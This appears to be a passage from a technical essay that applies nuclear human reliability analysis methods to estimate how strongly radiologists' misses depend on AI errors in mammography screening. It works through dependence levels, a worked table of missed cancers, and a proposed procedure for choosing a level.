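SPAR-H also has a rule for a series of checkers. If an error is the third in the series, dependence is at least moderate, and if it is the fourth, dependence is at least high. If the AI's miss counts as the first error, a lone radiologist's miss is the second, so the rule sets no minimum. Where two radiologists read each image, the second radiologist's miss would be the third error, so dependence would be at least moderate. But Whaley and Kelly restrict the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder, so it fits better when the second radiologist sees the first one's marks than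 when the second reads alone.

They also want analysts to know why the first failure happened. If operators understood the situation but slipped, their next error is no more likely than usual. The AI equivalent might be a software fault that gives an obvious cancer a low score. The cancer is easy to see, so the AI and the radiologist don't share a difficulty, but the low score can still influence the radiologist, who sees the same score whatever caused it.

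Many nuclear analysts also set a minimum for the joint human error probability. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace this practice to NRC guidance, which suggested a floor of about 0.00001 for all the human failures in one accident sequence because a random event such as a heart attack could defeat several actions at once. Later guidance sometimes lowered the floor to 0.000001. Neither number has a particular technical basis.

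These floors have no effect in image reading. If an AI misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 29% of those, the joint probability is 0.029 even with zero dependence, which is 2,900 times the higher floor. A more useful minimum would be the share of cancers that do not show on the image.

A newer method does not use dependence levels. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the final version, which the Electric Power Research Institute released in 2025. The analyst adds a separate event to the risk model, such as a crew misjudging its priorities, that makes a whole group of actions fail together. For image reading, the event could be that the tumour is not visible in the image.

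The idea transfers well, except for the quicker of the method's two ways to set the event's probability, which uses the lowest probability of a thinking error among the actions in the group. For an AI that misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist who misses 29%, the event's probability would be 10%. The radiologist would then also miss every cancer the AI missed, which is complete dependence.

### What the choice changes in 10,000 cancers

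Suppose an AI misses 1,000 of 10,000 cancers. The table shows how many of these the radiologist also misses. The last column adds the cancers the AI finds but the radiologist still misses, which in the running example are 8% of 9,000, or 720.

| Dependence | Both miss, *k* = 0.01 | Both miss, *k* = 0.29 | All missed cancers, *k* = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 290 | 1,010 |
| Low | 60 | 326 | 1,046 |
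| Moderate | 151 | 391 | 1,111 |
| High | 505 | 645 | 1,365 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| Measured, *C* = 0.61 | – | 610 | 1,330 |

When *k* is 0.01, the number of double misses depends mostly on the dependence level. Moving from zero to low dependence adds 50 double misses, while doubling *k* to 0.02 at zero dependence adds only 10. When *k* is 0.29, an error in *k* can matter more than the level. Moving from zero to low dependence adds 36 double misses, but mistakenly using the all-cancer rate of 0.15 removes 140.

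A *k* of 0.01 could describe tumours so obvious that unaided radiologists rarely miss them. If a software fault gave such tumours low scores, nearly all the double misses would come from the AI's influence, so the analyst should focus mostly on estimating *d*.

Without AI, the radiologists in the example miss 15% of all cancers, or 1,500. Compared with that, the tool helps at every level of dependence except complete dependence, where it seems to add 220 missed cancers. It breaks even at 780 double misses, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.69. A hospital deciding whether to use this tool therefore needs to know whether *d* could be above 0.69, but not whether dependence is low or moderate.

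Rounding *d* to a dependence level can change the conclusion about whether the tool helps. A *d* of 0.72 rounds to high dependence, for which the table shows 1,365 missed cancers, well below 1,500. The unrounded value gives 1,521, which means the tool does slight harm.

### The case for zero dependence

Zero dependence is most plausible when the radiologist reads the image and records a decision before the AI output appears, because the output cannot influence a decision already made. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, similarly recommends that when nuclear regulators use AI to review safety documents, a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the output for findings where an undetected AI error would have serious consequences.

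Recording the reader's decision before showing the advice protects that first decision but not the final one. In the mammography experiment that tested both orders, radiologists who saw the advice second still changed many correct readings to wrong ones. Recording the first decision does little for the patient if only the final one counts.

The first reading therefore has to affect what happens to the patient. A hospital could, for example, refer a woman for further assessment whenever the first reading was suspicious, even if the radiologist dropped the suspicion after seeing the AI output. Of the 100 readings in the earlier example, 29 were wrong at first, and three of those were corrected after the advice. This rule would leave 26 wrong, compared with 61 if the last answer stands. Of 1,000 cancers that the AI misses, the radiologist would then also miss 260 instead of 610.

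The drawback is more false alarms, because radiologists could no longer use a correct low score to dismiss a mistaken suspicion about a healthy woman. Sending these disagreements to a second radiologist would limit recalls, but the AI output might sway that radiologist too if they saw it.

Some cancers are also still hard for both the readers and the AI. Readers miss 290 of the 1,000 cancers in their first readings, without any influence from the AI, so *k* still has to be estimated from cancers that the AI misses.

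Radiologists who know that AI advice will follow might also take less care over their first reading. That would raise *k*, but comparing first readings with final ones would not reveal the increase. The analyst would need a baseline from radiologists who expected no AI help.

In their method, Kichline and colleagues do not let an analyst assume zero dependence between the two failures, even after ruling out every dependence factor in Step 2. The analyst must still apply the minimum joint probability if there is one.

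Zero dependence is defensible for the AI's influence if three conditions hold: the AI's output stays hidden during the first reading, the AI cannot cancel a suspicion from that reading, and *k* comes from cancers that the AI misses. It is not a reasonable default for radiologists who see the AI's marks from the start.

### The case for complete dependence

Complete dependence accurately describes a workflow in which nobody examines the cases that the AI clears. In the archive of a million screening examinations, the half with the lower AI scores contained 363 cancers. If a screening programme let the AI clear that half without a radiologist, all 363 would be missed at screening. Fewer than 363 would be additional misses, because the original radiologists had also missed some of them.

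Where radiologists do read the images, analysts can use complete dependence as a screening bound, a deliberately pessimistic first estimate. Kichline and colleagues let analysts skip the dependence analysis if setting the second failure's probability to 1 does not change the final result. If a hospital's limit were 2,000 missed cancers in 10,000, the analyst in the example would not need to estimate *d*, because complete dependence gives 1,720, which is within the limit.

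This bound hides the differences between workflows. It gives 1,000 double misses whether no radiologist reads the images, a radiologist reads them with the marks in view, or a radiologist's first suspicion always stands. In the example, the actual numbers are 1,000, 610 and 260, respectively. A hospital that mistook the bound for an estimate would see no reason to pay for the human check or to hide the AI output during the first reading.

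Presley and colleagues similarly criticise minimum joint probabilities, because applying one everywhere can distort the ranking of risks and doesn't show a plant how to improve. Thornsbury and colleagues criticise older methods that assume full dependence unless the analyst can justify a lower level. Analysts using these methods have to evaluate thousands or tens of thousands of failure combinations, and the results are often too conservative to be worth the effort.

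An analyst can reasonably use the bound to test whether a decision is safe in the worst case, but failing that test doesn't prove harm. The tool in the example fails because its worst case is 1,720 missed cancers, more than the 1,500 that radiologists miss alone. Yet at the measured *C* of 0.61, the tool prevents 170 missed cancers, so rejecting it because of the bound would hurt patients.

The bound must also be pessimistic about the total number of missed cancers. THERP's equations for success would lower that total to 1,000, as in the earlier example of rounding up. Kichline and colleagues avoid this reduction because current practice does not lower a failure probability after an earlier success. An analyst should likewise hold the 720 other missed cancers fixed while raising *C*.

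### Recent proposals for AI advice

Researchers have begun to propose ways to include AI advice in human reliability analysis, but the proposals discussed here contain no measured value of *C*.

*PSA Integration*, a web page about AI advice in nuclear risk models, divides each decision into four branches according to whether the AI is right or wrong and whether the operator follows or overrides it. The page labels the branch in which an operator follows wrong advice "automation bias". But in 26 of the running example's 61 misses on that branch, the answer was already wrong before the advice appeared.

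The page defines its automation bias factor as the probability that an operator follows the advice without evaluating it independently. If that probability is *d*, and operators who do evaluate the advice fail as often as they would unaided, then

*C* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*k*

which is THERP's equation with its terms rearranged. The page calls for new models because human-AI dependence lies between zero and complete. THERP already covers that range, so the more pressing need is for data.

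Because data are lacking, *PSA Integration* suggests testing whether the tool still brings a net benefit under pessimistic values for both the AI's reliability and automation bias. A tool that passes this test is probably worth having. But the tool in the example would fail the test under complete dependence, the most pessimistic value possible, even though it is beneficial.

*Report 5*, a companion page, concludes that SPAR-H cannot represent the combination of an earlier human action, an AI recommendation and the operator's response. Double reading with AI has this same structure. *Report 5* also states that no data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026 and that all its numbers are illustrative. Reader studies could supply real numbers for medicine, but applying them to control rooms would be hard to justify because the tasks and baseline error rates are so different.

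*Report 5* describes IDHEAS-ECA, the parent method of IDHEAS-DEP, as the easiest to extend. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. *Report 5* classes automation bias as a failure of decision-making. This classification may be premature for missed cancers, because the eye-tracking results do not establish whether radiologists saw the tumours and dismissed them or never saw them.

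Stein asks, "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" but does not estimate the probability that someone will, which is 1 − *C*. The paper cites medical studies in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after automated guidance. If used as *d*, these rates would suggest low or moderate dependence, but they apparently include cases in which the guidance was right.

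Another result in Stein's paper is easier to convert. Residents' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) fell from 57% to 48% when researchers gave them deliberately wrong computer interpretations. If both figures are for the same recordings, and 57% is the unaided accuracy, *d* is 0.16, or moderate dependence.

Stein also cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation failed to flag. An analyst should therefore not assume that a second radiologist will make up for the first one's reliance on the AI.

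In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri analyse the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. They calculate error probabilities for the crew's tasks but leave the probability of AI errors to future work. For one kind of error in holding the control column, stress and poor attention raise the probability from 0.00029 to 0.0008. With baselines this small, the choice of dependence level would matter far more than in image reading, because even low dependence would raise the probability to about 0.05.

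The network model by Cheng and colleagues offers a way to calculate the effect of shared difficulty, although it does not deal with AI advice. In the model, a first failure changes the probability of a hidden common cause, which in turn changes the probability of a second failure. In the earlier example of easy and hard cancers, an AI miss raises the chance that a cancer is hard from 20% to 60%, which raises the radiologists' expected miss rate from 15% to 29%. The network would need a separate link from the AI's output to the radiologist to represent the AI's influence.

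### A procedure for assigning a level

The following procedure combines the sensitivity checks of the nuclear methods with what reader studies can measure.

1. Treat missed disease and false alarms as separate failures, each with its own *k* and *d*.
2. Find out whether anyone examines the cases that the AI clears. If nobody does, *C* is 1. If somebody does, run the model once with *C* = 1 and the other error rates fixed, and stop if the decision stays the same.
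3. Look for studies with similar readers and a similar interface. Keep trainees apart from specialists, and advice shown from the start apart from advice shown after a first reading.
4. Write down which cases *k* comes from. If it comes from cases the AI gets wrong, use only the influence part of *d*. If it comes from all cases, use the total *d*, corrected for the hospital's own mix of cases.
5. Run the model with a range of values for *d* that reflects the study's confidence interval and any doubt about the baseline. If the model accepts only levels, run it with every level that the range touches.
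6. If the decision is the same throughout the range, report the best estimate and the range. If it changes, base the decision on the upper end until better evidence is available.

In the running example, the interval for *d* that allows for paired readings runs from 0.22 to 0.61. Over this range, the radiologists and the AI would together miss between 446 and 723 of the 1,000 cancers, and the total would be between 1,166 and 1,443. The tool beats unaided reading throughout the range, so the hospital can use it without determining whether dependence is moderate or high.

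The most cautious of the earlier intervals reaches 0.71, which gives a total of 1,514 missed cancers. That is only 14 more than without AI, but under the last step it is enough that the hospital would not introduce the tool in this form, although the best estimate is that the tool would prevent 170 missed cancers.

This drawback is the main argument against always using the upper end. When their sensitivity study casts doubt on a decision, Presley and colleagues examine the scenarios responsible and the safeguards against them, rather than applying an arbitrary limit. They then either accept the uncertainty or propose a change.

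The obvious change for the hospital is to make the first reading count. If the radiologists otherwise behaved as in the example, double misses would fall to about 260 and the total to at most 980. The hospital would have to decide whether the extra false alarms were acceptable, but would no longer need to know exactly how strongly the AI influences its radiologists.
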